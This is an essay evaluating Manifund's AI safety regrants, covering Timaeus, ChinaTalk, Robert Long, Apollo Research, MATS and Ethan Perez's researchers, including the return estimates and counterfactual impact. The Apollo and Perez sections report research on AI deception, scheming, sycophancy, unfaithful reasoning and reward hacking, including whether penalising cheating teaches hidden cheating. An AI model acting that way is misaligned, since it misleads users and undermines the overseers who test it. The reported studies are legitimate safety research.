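Timaeus received only 12% of the money it asked for, so much of the plan unsurprisingly went undone. But the founders of Resolution write that none of the non-profits working on alignment theory, presumably including Timaeus, has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. Timaeus also predicted that it would have concrete alignment techniques within two years, which came true only if new ways of measuring networks count as alignment techniques.

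### The 53-fold return

Manifund asks what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup and their grants had bought shares. Judging by the founding team, it thinks roughly half of Resolution's funding might be due to Timaeus. To allow for Irving's importance, it credits Timaeus with only 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million. That is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023.

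Manifund estimates the value of a share from the money raised by assuming that the group sells the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction is a tenth, the group is worth about $6 million when it raises $599,700 and $320 million when it raises $32 million. On this assumption, the regrantors' $143,000 grew to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund gives as its total regranting budget to date.

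The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Return | Value of the regrantors' $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's: 20% of $160 million | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| 20% of the $108 million base grant | 36 times | $5.2 million |
| 10% of $160 million | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| 20% of $160 million, after selling 20% in each of three later rounds | 27 times | $3.9 million |
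| 50% of $160 million | 133 times | $19.1 million |
| 50% of $160 million, after selling 20% in each of three later rounds | 68 times | $9.8 million |

Timaeus's share of the credit makes the most difference. Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus, and Resolution presents Murfet alongside Irving as its senior scientific leadership, so 20% may be too low. On the other hand, the heads of Resolution's research areas will report to Irving, who helped develop the main technique that companies now use to align their models. Introducing Irving on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Reed described him as one of a handful of people who have worked on every part of AI safety.

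Much of the money will also pay for staff with no link to Timaeus. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, for example, announces the move of one such group of researchers. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit for the grant, the part credited to it no longer covers Manifund's whole budget.

Manifund also leaves out dilution, the reduction in earlier investors' ownership when a startup issues new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of three rounds, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the regrantors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original stake, and their return would have fallen from 53 times to 27. The omission matters because Manifund itself assumes that Timaeus sells the same fraction every year. If that fraction is more than about 12%, the grant is worth less than $5.2 million.

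Even a 27-fold return would be superb for an investor, but it is unclear what it means for a donor. A startup's value depends on the profits investors expect, whereas a grant is money spent in the hope of results. If two groups made the same discovery but one needed ten times as much money, Manifund's method would give that group's first donor ten times the return. Resolution's founders also say that AI safety funding is growing quickly, so part of the 53-fold increase probably reflects the field's growth.

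The calculation also doesn't show that the regrantors did better than other donors. Manifund treats all the money from one year as a single round, so SFF's $455,000 earns the same return as the regrantors' money and grows to about $24 million, even though SFF paid months later. Manifund uses the example to argue for giving early, but its method assigns no extra value to being first in 2023.

Manifund chose this example because it turned out well. Its regrantors have backed 201 projects, and luck or the choice of measure probably helped the one that went on to receive the biggest grant. This would be less of a problem for a venture capital fund, where one big winner can pay for many failures. In the same summer, Abramovitch and Hubinger gave $30,000 to Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple for research that combined brain-computer interfaces with a method of steering AI models. Abramovitch reported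 that, by early 2024, the project had not reached the minimum funding it needed, work had not started, and the money was in Thiergart's account.

### What the first money changed

Unlike an investor's profit, the value of a regrant depends on what would have happened without it. Hoogland says the regrants let Timaeus start months earlier. He is also "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support helped it win later grants, including SFF's, and Manifund thinks so too. But Richardson believes Timaeus would probably have found the other money anyway. Richardson had just joined Manifund's staff and had reason to claim more for the grant, so his concession deserves some weight.

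Timaeus had already applied to SFF when it posted its proposal, and SFF paid that autumn, so the regrantors' money probably came only a few months before SFF's. Still, a few months can matter to people deciding whether to take another job, and nobody knew in August that SFF would fund Timaeus.

The regrantors supplied 24% of the money that Timaeus raised in 2023, and Manifund's $7.6 million is 24% of $32 million. If the $7.6 million is read as a measure of what the grant changed, it implies a 24% chance that Timaeus would have come to nothing without the grant. Richardson's view that other funding was probable but not guaranteed is consistent with that chance, but also with much lower ones. If the chance was 10%, the grant was worth $3.2 million on Manifund's own measure, plus whatever the earlier start was worth.

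Manifund thinks an earlier start is worth a lot. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If so, starting a safety project three months earlier could matter a great deal. But a three-month head start in 2023 helps at that point only if the project is still three months further along. Resolution's founders say they started when they did because AI models had recently become good enough to help with theory. An earlier start for Timaeus would not have changed when that happened, though it may have given the team more results and experience by then.

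Manifund claims more broadly that the timing of a donation can matter far more than the choice of recipient. It says the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than an extra donation today. A young project needs little money, few people have noticed it, and established funders may each be waiting for another to pay, so one early grant can decide whether the project happens.

Abramovitch, one of Timaeus's backers, has argued nearly the opposite. Explaining a token $1 grant to an animal welfare charity in 2023, he wrote that too much money was going into new charities because donors like to be the reason a charity exists. Many of these charities fail, and in his view the point of starting them is to find the few that deserve much more money. Both arguments apply to Timaeus. The regrantors' $143,000 got the research started, but it would have achieved little if larger funders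 had not followed.

A commenter on Manifund's estimate suggested a way to reward early donors without calculating their share of a project's success. If a small funder backs a project and a larger funder later supports it, the small funder is repaid from the larger grant. Small funders now have a reason to avoid projects they expect Coefficient Giving to fund. This rule would give them a reason to fund those projects first, which would help if small funders really are faster. Manifund replied that SFF already does something similar, and said it would like any donor who backed an excellent project to be repaid, whether or not they had joined a particular scheme. If SFF had followed the commenter's rule in 2023, the four regrantors would have had $143,200 back within months to give away again. But unless SFF had increased its grant to match, Timaeus would have lost nearly a third of its second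 round of funding.

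## ChinaTalk and Robert Long: one part-time regrantor's small grants

Evan Hubinger, who gave Timaeus most of its first money, knew the subject and had mentored the founder. Joel Becker, who became a regrantor in July 2023, said he had no serious expertise in any particular area. He hoped to make up for this with an unusually large professional network and skill at judging people, which he had practised while running a selective fellowship program that Austin Chen had taken part in. Fifteen people applied to be regrantors in the week after Manifund announced its regranting program, according to Chen's *what we're funding (week 1)* (2023), and Becker was one of the first two to get a budget.

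Becker had about $50,000 and looked for projects that other funders might miss because the sums were small, the politics were awkward or the people involved didn't know they should ask. He also meant some of his grants as signals to other funders, who can end up playing "funder chicken", each waiting for another to pay for a project they all think is good. A small public grant could show them that someone had looked at the project and was willing to fund it.

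Becker's ledger shows that he spent the whole budget, plus a $1,000 gift from a donor, on eight projects:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk (Jordan Schneider) | $17,550 | Newsletter and podcast coverage of China and AI |
| Good Ancestors Policy (Greg Sadler) | $10,000 | Expenses of an Australian policy group |
| ALERT (Nuño Sempere) | $8,000 | Starting an emergency response team |
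| Robert Long | $7,200 | Five weeks of research on AI consciousness |
| Holly Elmore | $2,500 | Organising public support for a moratorium on frontier AI |
| The Base Rate Times (Marcel van Diemen) | $2,500 | A news site that uses forecasts |
| Zhonghao He | $1,750 | Research linking neuroscience and AI interpretability |
| Alexa Pan | $1,500 | Explaining a Chinese agency's role in AI governance |

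Some of the less famous grants also had results. Sempere's project became Sentinel, which pairs a team of forecasters with people ready to respond to a catastrophe, as Manifund's *Fund Sentinel for Q4 2024* describes. Another donor to Good Ancestors Policy endorsed Becker's reasoning on Manifund, adding that good policies can spread from Australia and citing plain tobacco packaging, which more than 20 countries copied.

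### A campaigner and a scholarship

Holly Elmore had left a job researching wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities to campaign for a moratorium on developing frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Her Manifund proposal requested $85,000 for six months, including $50,000 in salary. She wanted to build a large group of non-expert voters who understood the issue well enough to support a pause, much as environmentalists support green policies.

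In a comment on the proposal, Elmore (2023) argued that people in AI safety relied too heavily on quiet influence. Several had told her they were afraid of upsetting AI companies, which might then stop cooperating with them. She thought that animal welfare groups negotiating with companies over cage sizes do better because louder groups such as PETA pressure the same companies. In her view, AI safety had negotiators but almost nobody applying pressure from outside.

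Elmore took seriously the technical objection that AI could advance suddenly after a moratorium ended if the moratorium had stopped companies from using more computing power but researchers had kept improving their algorithms. She still saw no better plan, because she didn't think researchers would solve alignment without more time.

Because Manifund is a charity with limits on lobbying, Elmore rewrote her campaign proposal to cover only work that such a charity could fund, and warned that some of it might still count towards the limit. Becker's $2,500 was 3% of Elmore's budget, and Chen also contributed. A commenter on Manifund's newsletter expected her mostly to fail, reasoning that most advocacy does.

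Elmore did found an organisation, PauseAI US, which lobbies and organises volunteers in support of an international treaty to pause frontier AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile, *Holly Elmore*. PauseAI US's later funding proposal lists directors of operations and organising alongside her, and one donor who commented on it had given $90,000. Becker deserves little credit for this, because Elmore had quit her job before he gave anything and another donor was already covering two months of her expenses.

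Becker and Renan Araujo, a fellow regrantor, also created the Aurora Scholarship, which offered $600 a week for four to eight weeks of part-time research on AI safety or governance. They invited nine people who were Chinese nationals or had lived in China, all recommended by a source they trusted. Each scholar had to find their own supervisor. Becker and Araujo hoped that a finished project would help the scholars get into a PhD program or a think tank. They excluded junior researchers who were in China at the time, to reduce the risk of harm.

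One scholar was Alexa Pan, a Yale undergraduate supervised by Matt Sheehan, a well-known China analyst. In *Explainer and analysis of CNCERT/CC (国家互联网应急中心)*, she proposed to study China's national centre for responding to computer emergencies, which was becoming important in AI governance. She estimated a 20% to 40% chance of finding too little public information. Becker and Araujo gave $1,500 each. Manifund was delighted because it had hoped regrantors would start their own programs.

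Pan's ledger shows that she didn't withdraw the $3,000 until about two years after receiving it. The delay suggests she didn't need the money urgently, though it doesn't show whether she finished the research on time. If the scholarship helped her, it was probably through the supervisor, the deadline and the line on her CV.

### ChinaTalk

ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast on China, technology and US-China relations. In mid-2023 it had 26,000 subscribers and ran on $35,000 a year, mostly from subscriptions. Its founder, Jordan Schneider, worked on it part-time and supported himself by consulting. He sought $150,000 through the Manifund grant page *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*. He wanted to give up consulting and spend $85,000 on a full-time researcher for a year. He believed this researcher would be the only one in the English-speaking world working solely on China and AI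 safety.

Becker was a long-time listener and admired the show, so he was suspicious that no philanthropist had paid for what seemed to be the best English-language coverage of China he could find. Funders might have known too little about China, considered the grant too small or feared political trouble, none of which would have bothered him. But it would have mattered a great deal if Schneider only sounded like an expert to a novice such as Becker, or if other people got much less out of the podcast than he did.

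A call with Schneider mostly reassured Becker. Schneider had hoped to live on subscriptions and had only recently started raising money. Effective altruists were particularly wary of anything that looked like encouraging an AI race with China, but Becker thought ChinaTalk made the situation more transparent without pushing for a race. He also heard that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was very enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider such a small grant. Manifund says it exists to make small grants like this, which larger funders are too busy to consider.

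Schneider had left Muehlhauser's praise out of his proposal. Becker took this as a good sign, because someone trying to manipulate him would have put it in the first few lines. The grant now seemed too good to be true, so he consulted two people he trusted, including a China expert who had once been mildly sceptical of Schneider's technical knowledge. Both supported the grant, and Becker offered $10,000, calling ChinaTalk perhaps the best opportunity on Manifund so far. He hoped it would get at least $50,000 from regrantors.

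ChinaTalk got $37,550, which Manifund has rounded to both $37,000 and $38,000. Becker gave $17,550 in five payments, and Hubinger added $20,000 in 2024. By his second payment, Becker had become "more bearish" about the grant, though he still broadly stood by it and was excited by Schneider's recent interviews.

Schneider's ledger shows that he withdrew the first $10,000 in 2023 but left the rest of Becker's money in the account until Hubinger's arrived, so ChinaTalk used only $10,000 of regrants in the first year. That was still large relative to an annual budget of $35,000. Manifund says the regrants let Schneider do less consulting, but they fell far short of also paying for the researcher.

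ChinaTalk has grown. In 2025, Richardson counted 51,000 subscribers and praised its early coverage of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that surprised most Western observers in January of that year. ChinaTalk had published a translated interview with DeepSeek's chief executive before then. ChinaTalk's site now lists a team of five and describes it as a hybrid of think tank and media outlet. The site also lists the later grants that Manifund mentions, from Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures and Macroscopic Ventures, and others, including one from Anthropic. It does not list Manifund, the first outside funder.

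The subscriber numbers are weak evidence about the regrants. ChinaTalk's audience nearly doubled in about a year and a half after Becker's first payment, but Schneider reported 140% growth in the year before it. The staff and the later grants are better evidence that Becker chose well, since several funders eventually reached the same view.

It is less clear whether he brought those funders in. Looking back on his first budget, Becker noted that most of his projects had since received significant money from others, but that ChinaTalk, his biggest bet, was an exception. Timaeus had waited only a few months for its next grant. ChinaTalk's longer wait suggests that Becker's public support did little to attract other funders, but also that nobody else was about to fund it. His money was therefore more likely to have made a difference than the early money for Timaeus, though the amount was much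 smaller.

### Five weeks of Robert Long's time

Robert Long is a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, and whether they could be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. By 2023 he had led a research group on digital minds at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had just released a report on AI consciousness. The grant came about because Becker had shared a house with Long for a couple of months that year, which Becker disclosed in his write-up.

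Long had ideas for experiments that needed access to the most advanced models. Becker heard him wonder whether to ask contacts at AI companies for a desk and access, then decide against it because he was busy and the request might be annoying. Becker found this "preposterous" because Long was one of the world's leading experts and thought there was a worrying chance of conscious AI in the not-too-distant future. Becker thought Long should have been asking himself whether to start a research group as soon as possible.

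Becker worked out the size of the grant from Long's diary. Interviews, popular writing, job applications and fundraising took up a little under half of Long's time, or about 20 hours a week. Over five weeks that came to 100 hours, which Becker rounded up to 120 and funded at $60 an hour, for a grant of $7,200. Long promised in *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood* to spend the time on experiments and on a strategy for the field. Becker left room for other donors to fund more of Long's time, and five smaller gifts brought the total to $12,020.

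Becker said he felt far out of his depth in the science and was relying on Long to be sensible. He also didn't think Long needed the money "in some sense", but believed that people should be paid for important work. The ledger supports his view of Long's need for the money, since Long withdrew $10,000 and left $2,020 in the account.

In his final report, posted at least a year later, Long called Becker's grant "absolutely clutch". He and Ethan Perez of Anthropic had already started a paper on whether what AI systems say about themselves could be evidence of their moral status, and the money helped him finish it sooner. The paper grew into a small research program, including a 2024 study of whether language models can learn about themselves by introspection.

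About a year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. In November 2024 it released *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which Long co-wrote to guide AI companies and others while the evidence is still uncertain. Manifund reports that Eleos has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. Manifund also credits Eleos with conducting the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

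Anthropic took the subject seriously when it released that model. Longview Philanthropy's *Digital sentience funding opportunities* notes that 22 of the 123 pages in Claude 4's model card, which describes how Anthropic tested the model, concern Claude 4's potential moral patienthood. That fits Manifund's account, although the page count doesn't show how much of the work Eleos did.

Eleos remains tiny, with three people when Rodriguez interviewed Long for a podcast in November 2025 and four listed on the jobs site Built In. According to MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, one of Eleos's current priorities is to work more closely with the leading AI companies, as Becker had wanted Long to do in 2023.

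The $7,200 grant plausibly paid for several weeks of research at a time when journalists and job applications were also taking up Long's time. It would be a stretch to credit the grant with all this, since Long already had the expertise and contacts and would probably have found some way to keep working on AI consciousness. Becker's advice to think bigger may have mattered more than his money, but Becker had been giving it since early 2023, before he had a budget.

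### Is a regrantor's first money the best?

Becker concluded that he had been wrong about his main advantage. Only the Good Ancestors Policy grant came from asking his network for recommendations, and only Long's came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that good leads come from talking to well-connected people in person, and 2023 had been an unusually isolated year for him. The people he asked also didn't usually look for new projects or come up with them.

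His $50,000 budget was another obstacle. People don't tell a regrantor with so little money that a brilliant friend should start an organisation, because the friend would need far more. Becker could help new organisations get started, as he did with Long, but he couldn't pay for a first year of salaries.

He was happier with his strategy of filling gaps. He was the first donor to nearly all the projects he funded, and three of the eight recipients asked for funding only because of him. He also did not fund some projects he liked because other people could judge them better, and grantmakers with more expertise later funded all of them.

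Regranting also changed how Becker gave away his own money. He now felt responsible for whether projects happened, didn't want to look foolish in front of his peers, and had to choose among projects that nobody had yet approved. His earlier donations seemed complacent to him by comparison. He planned to stop his recurring gifts and give larger sums less often, after more thought. He was prepared to leave the Giving What We Can Pledge, a public promise to give away a share of one's income, if this new approach went against its spirit.

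Becker worried mainly about larger budgets, because a regrantor sees only a few opportunities while a central fund can choose from a long queue of applications. Suppose a regrantor knows of only five excellent projects, which need $10,000 each. The first $50,000 will look very well spent, but the next $50,000 will have to go to weaker ones. Anyone who judges the regrantor by the first five grants will expect too much of the rest. Becker thought this might change if many more people applied through Manifund's site.

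This worry is consistent with Manifund's 2026 claim that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Both rest on the assumption that a grantmaker's best ideas run out, and both are reasons to keep finding new regrantors. Becker was less concerned that quality would fall as Manifund added more people.

Manifund's spending plans instead favor proven regrantors. If it raises $5 million for 2026, it might give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each ($3 million in total) and 20 others $50,000 each ($1 million in total). Manifund has argued that larger budgets reward good grants and give more authority to people who have shown good judgement.

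Becker's experience is a better argument for larger budgets. If $50,000 is too little to start an organisation, a regrantor with $200,000 can consider projects that were too expensive before, and may hear about more of them. People also come across new projects as their careers change. Becker joined METR, which tests AI models, and by 2026 he worked at Anthropic, according to Manifund. Manifund now hopes to make Long and Schneider regrantors too.

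Becker's later grants may eventually test his prediction. By mid-2026 he had given another $350,000 to six projects, nearly two-thirds of it to Lyptus Research and AI Digest. These grants averaged about $58,000 per project, compared with about $6,400 in the first round. ChinaTalk and Long are among the six successes Manifund highlighted in 2026, all of which received regrants in the program's first seven months. This fits Becker's theory, but those projects have also had the most time to succeed.

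## Apollo Research, MATS and Ethan Perez's mentees: large grants to known teams

While Becker divided about $50,000 among eight projects, three larger grants made up nearly half of the $2.01 million that Manifund paid out in grants in 2023. Apollo Research, a new lab that tests AI models for deception, received about $335,000. The training program MATS received $190,000, and researchers working under Ethan Perez of Anthropic received $400,000 for computing.

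Larger funders already knew all three teams, which were closely linked through MATS. Apollo co-founder Marius Hobbhahn had trained at MATS with Evan Hubinger as his mentor, and eight of Perez's eleven collaborators came from MATS.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with eight people. Its main concern was deceptive alignment, in which an AI model behaves well during testing while hiding different aims. A sufficiently advanced model of this kind could pass every behavioural test, so Apollo planned to combine such tests with interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. Apollo sought about $600,000 in *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* for three more technical staff. Each would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads.

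Tristan Hume gave Apollo $200,000, Hubinger $100,000 and Marcus Abramovitch about $10,000. Hubinger wrote that Apollo's plan was pretty close to his ideal for a new alignment organisation. Hume, who worked at Anthropic, said research by Hobbhahn and a colleague had already contributed to Anthropic's interpretability work. He also thought Apollo could make progress without a big company's computing power, and could hire people in London who would struggle to get a US visa. Abramovitch expected Apollo to be "very hard to beat" and thought it might be able to use more than $20 million a year within four years.

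Hubinger worried that Apollo might grow too fast, and that AI companies might not give a small outside lab access to their best models. In that case, its staff might do more good working inside those companies. Apollo replied that it had more experiments planned than people to run them, and that it could pause after one round of hiring.

The regrantors' first $310,000 covered about half of the request. Apollo estimated that one person's work cost $200,000 a year, so this was enough for roughly a year and a half. Smaller donations later brought the total on Apollo's Manifund ledger to $339,409. Apollo reported little on the grant. It pointed donors to a general update on its first year, and much later closed the project "after forgetting about it for a long time".

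Apollo's research record is much stronger. Apollo says it tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and published the first evidence that leading models can scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In 2025 it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies and worked with OpenAI to study how to reduce scheming. Manifund says Apollo has around forty staff.

The companies did give Apollo access to their models, so Hubinger's second worry proved less serious than it looked. But access is still a problem. In September 2026 Apollo argued that testing a finished model misses trouble that starts earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

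Abramovitch had hoped Apollo would stay a non-profit instead of selling audits, although Apollo's proposal already mentioned plans to become a company. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal form includes a social mission. It also set up a separate product team. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its first product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents as they work.

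### Funder chicken

In a note added to Richardson's review of past regrants, Austin Chen recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Apollo and Timaeus. He said everyone thought both were obviously good, but it wasn't clear whose budget should pay for them.

Suppose two regrantors each have $100,000 and consider Apollo the best use of it, but each also has a second choice that is almost as good. Each would like the other to fund Apollo so that they can fund their own second choice. If both wait, Apollo gets nothing. If both fund Apollo without talking to each other, it gets $200,000, perhaps more than either thought it needed, and neither second choice gets funded.

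Hume and Hubinger avoided both outcomes by settling the total first. They agreed that $300,000 was a reasonable sum for Apollo's initial operations, then divided it according to how much each preferred Apollo to other possible grants. Hume's preference was stronger, so he paid twice as much. For Timaeus, Rachel Weinberg first offered to add 10% to other people's gifts, and Hubinger took up the offer by giving $100,000.

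Chen advised funders to think like angel investors, who are eager to get into good startups early. But angel investors are eager because they get a share of the company, while a regrantor who funds a project first gets no stake and has less money left for other projects. Manifund can provide some of the missing incentive by giving bigger budgets to people who make good early grants, as it did for Hubinger and Abramovitch that summer.

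The big funders had the same problem, and two regrantors agreeing on a split could do little about it. Apollo said several funders had assumed someone else had already covered its whole funding gap, or had wanted to give less because they expected others to give more. Abramovitch couldn't understand why Open Philanthropy and SFF didn't fund Apollo in full. He guessed that they feared helping to start another company that would speed up AI, or were saving their money and leaving Apollo to other donors. He also pointed out that nobody was deciding how much Apollo should receive in total, so it spent a lot of time fundraising.

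### What the regrantors added to Apollo

Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. SFF had given about $500,000, and other funders just under $200,000. Regrantors supplied roughly 13% of the combined total of about $2.6 million. Manifund calls Apollo "less exciting" than some of its other successes because the larger funders gave first.

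Chen had raised this objection on the proposal. He expected other funders to give Apollo more, and suggested that regrantors might do better as the first to fund new groups. Apollo answered that it had enough money for about a year with its existing team but none for the three new positions. A short runway also discouraged experienced candidates. Apollo thought it could productively spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year, and noted that Redwood Research, another AI safety lab, had started with $10 million.

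The regrants therefore probably let Apollo hire one or two people sooner, but they are unlikely to have determined whether it survived. Even the earlier hiring is uncertain, because SFF had not finished its funding round and might have paid for the same positions.

Chen later defended such grants by arguing that an organisation with a good track record may use extra money better than a new one, even if it already has a lot. In August 2023 Apollo was three months old and had not yet published its main results, so the track record belonged to its staff. Abramovitch went further than Chen and thought donors should be wary of funding independent researchers until groups like Apollo had all the money they needed, because he would much rather see someone work at Apollo than alone. His view is nearly the opposite of Manifund's usual advice to look for small projects that larger funders have missed.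 Apollo's results since then support his judgement of the team, but they don't show that the regrantors' $335,000 did more there than it would have for a dozen independent researchers.

Manifund also estimates that the Apollo regrant earned a tenfold return, again counting later funding as if it were an investor's gain. That would make the $335,000 worth about $3.4 million. The calculation depends on Manifund's guess that Apollo raised about $20 million when it became a company in 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Inside Apollo* mentions a seed round led by the investor 50Y, which is evidence that the round happened but not of its size.

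Even if the guess is right, $20 million is only about eight times the $2.6 million Apollo had raised in 2023. Manifund probably divided by only the $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. A $10 million round would return about four times the $2.6 million, and a $40 million round about 15 times.

Timaeus's successor received a grant, whereas investors in Apollo are buying part of a business that sells monitoring software. A large investment round would therefore be good evidence that Apollo can make money, but weaker evidence that it has made AI safer.

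### MATS

MATS matches people who want to work on AI safety with experienced researchers, and provides housing, office space and seminars. Two regrantors and six other donors gave it $190,000 in 2023, including $150,000 from Hume. He wrote that the people he met there had impressed him, and gave Hobbhahn as an example. Hobbhahn's research at MATS had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team before he co-founded Apollo. Hume put $350,000 of his budget of about $400,000 into MATS and Apollo.

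MATS was much more precise than Apollo about how it spent the money. It reported that the donations paid for 8.5 additional scholars in winter 2023–24, at $22,400 each. Its cohorts had about 60 scholars by then, so Manifund donors paid for roughly one place in seven.

Hobbhahn's success is weak evidence of what the extra places were worth, because he would probably have got into a smaller program too. The additional money paid for people who only just made the cut. They were probably still strong, since MATS had 1,220 applicants for summer 2024 and expected to accept only 3% to 5% of them. Nobody can check what became of the 8.5 extra scholars, because all donations went into the same program. The alumni that MATS features include Nina Panickssery, a mentee of Hubinger's who now works at Anthropic, but she attended in summer 2023, before the extra places existed.

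MATS soon received much more from larger funders. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records a grant of $3,382,029, about 18 times what MATS had raised on Manifund in 2023. During 2024, MATS announced that it no longer needed money for that year's summer program, but it was still raising funds for the following winter. By late 2024, donations through Manifund had paid for a total of about eleven extra scholars, only two or three more than in the first winter.

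In its 2025 advice to regrantors, Manifund uses MATS as an example of a less exciting grant. It would rather see Hubinger fund the people he mentored there, because they have less money and fewer funders have heard of them. His grant to Timaeus fits this advice. But Hubinger met Hoogland and Hobbhahn through MATS, as his mentees. If regrantors rely on MATS to meet promising people, paying for more places in the program may give them more good projects to choose from later.

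Weinberg gave another argument for the grant in Manifund's review of 2023. She thought AI safety was shorter of good researchers than of money, and that MATS was an effective way to turn money into good researchers. She also noted that both regrantors who funded MATS worked at Anthropic and were willing to pay for the talent it brought to their company and field. This suggests they valued its graduates, but it also means they used charitable money to train people their own employer might hire.

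### Computing for Perez's collaborators

Perez's collaborators were running short of computing power and credits for commercial AI models, so he asked Leopold Aschenbrenner for help. Aschenbrenner gave them $200,000 within days. He respected Perez and liked the research, though he thought much of the benefit might come from training junior researchers. He expected the money to last a couple of months and was trying to get free credits from OpenAI before promising more.

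That October, Perez reported that two projects had become conference submissions and three more were making progress, but that the group had only about six weeks of money left. Aschenbrenner then gave his remaining $200,000. He relied on Perez's own account of the group's progress, but he was able to see some results before committing the second half.

Manifund's *4 different projects* sets out what the researchers planned, and each project led to a publication:

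- **Sycophancy**, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. They also tested the preference model that scored answers while Anthropic trained Claude 2. It preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time.
- **Debate**, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a judge with less information decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that human judges did better this way than when a single model argued for an answer that might be wrong. The paper won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, according to Perez's Manifund profile. Perez's proposal had hoped to go beyond debates that rely on quotes from a trusted text, but the judges in this study still had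 verified quotes to help them.
- **Honest reasoning.** Models often write out their reasoning before answering, but it may not reveal what really influenced them. The researchers behind *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trained a model to reason the same way with and without a misleading hint. On one test, this cut the share of biased but coherent explanations from 27% to 15%.
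- **Reward hacking**, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues trained a model on some flawed tasks and found that it exploited flaws in other tasks 2.6 times as often. The proposal had a more worrying question: whether penalising a model for cheating would teach it to cheat without getting caught.

The only paper with an acknowledgment of Manifund by name was not part of this plan. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues trained a simulated robot from written descriptions, using an AI model that compares images with text. The robot learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits. Perez had proposed the project, and his October update lists a paper on this subject as one of the two that the first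 $200,000 helped finish.

The other finished paper, on sycophancy, acknowledges computing money from Open Philanthropy and credits from OpenAI, so Aschenbrenner's grant was probably one of several sources. The grant's link to the remaining three papers is less direct. All three acknowledge FAR AI, the non-profit that administered the grant, but they also acknowledge Anthropic and MATS.

Large funders already knew of Perez. Open Philanthropy had recommended $425,800 for a group he led at the Fund for Alignment Research, to pay for four engineers and equipment. He also worked for a wealthy AI company. He could probably have found the money elsewhere, but perhaps not within days.

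Manifund's guidance lists computing as a good use of fast grants. The first $200,000, spread over two months, came to about $9,000 a month for each of the eleven researchers. They were already working full-time, so a delay would have wasted some of the time other funders were paying for.

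## Epoch AI, AI Frontiers and SaferAI: grants that Manifund's own review doubted

Jesse Richardson reviewed Manifund's past regrants in spring 2025, just after joining the organization. He admired the grants to Timaeus and ChinaTalk but thought three others were a poor fit for the program: $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI, $250,000 to the online magazine AI Frontiers, and $100,000 to SaferAI, a French non-profit.

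The three grants Richardson doubted were large for Manifund, totaling $550,000, compared with about $190,000 for the three he praised. All three date from around the winter of 2024–25, when little of the 2023 money was left, so they probably used about two-fifths of the roughly $1.3 million that regrantors received for 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave made the grants. They were among the five people the donor D had nominated in 2023, most of whom Manifund had found too busy to look for projects.

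Richardson wanted regrants to go to young projects that needed money quickly, that Open Philanthropy might miss, and that a regrantor was unusually well placed to judge. Manifund's advice to keep regrants local, small and fast is similar. Manifund stops counting a group as small at $1 million because by then the group probably has a public record and someone to raise funds, and the big funders should know about it. Ideally, Open Philanthropy wouldn't already know about a local grant. But Manifund told regrantors not to overthink this, since Open Philanthropy sometimes knows about a good project but misjudges it or can't fund it for reasons of reputation.

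Austin Chen, who added his own notes to the review, said he was grateful for all three grants and thought some of the recipients deserved much more. But he wanted regrants to resemble angel investments in people whom others undervalue, and these three looked to him like extra money for a startup that had already raised a large round. Other funders already knew the groups were good, so they learned little from a regrantor's support. Richardson called his own opinions low-confidence "hot takes".

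### A confidential benchmark for Epoch AI

Epoch AI tracks how fast AI is improving and builds benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do. In January 2025 Aschenbrenner paid $200,000 for the pilot of a new benchmark, to cover access to commercial models, people to label data, a software engineer and part of some researchers' salaries. Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI* gives almost no other details, because Epoch didn't want anyone to copy the idea before it was ready.

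Aschenbrenner argued that policymakers needed credible forecasts of when AI would reach human-level generality, and especially of when it could automate AI research. He thought highly of the people involved and had reviewed a budget, which was also confidential. Chen approved the grant despite wanting a fuller explanation. He said Manifund would have been happy to give Epoch unrestricted money anyway, and he expected Epoch to publish more once it released the benchmark, perhaps that summer.

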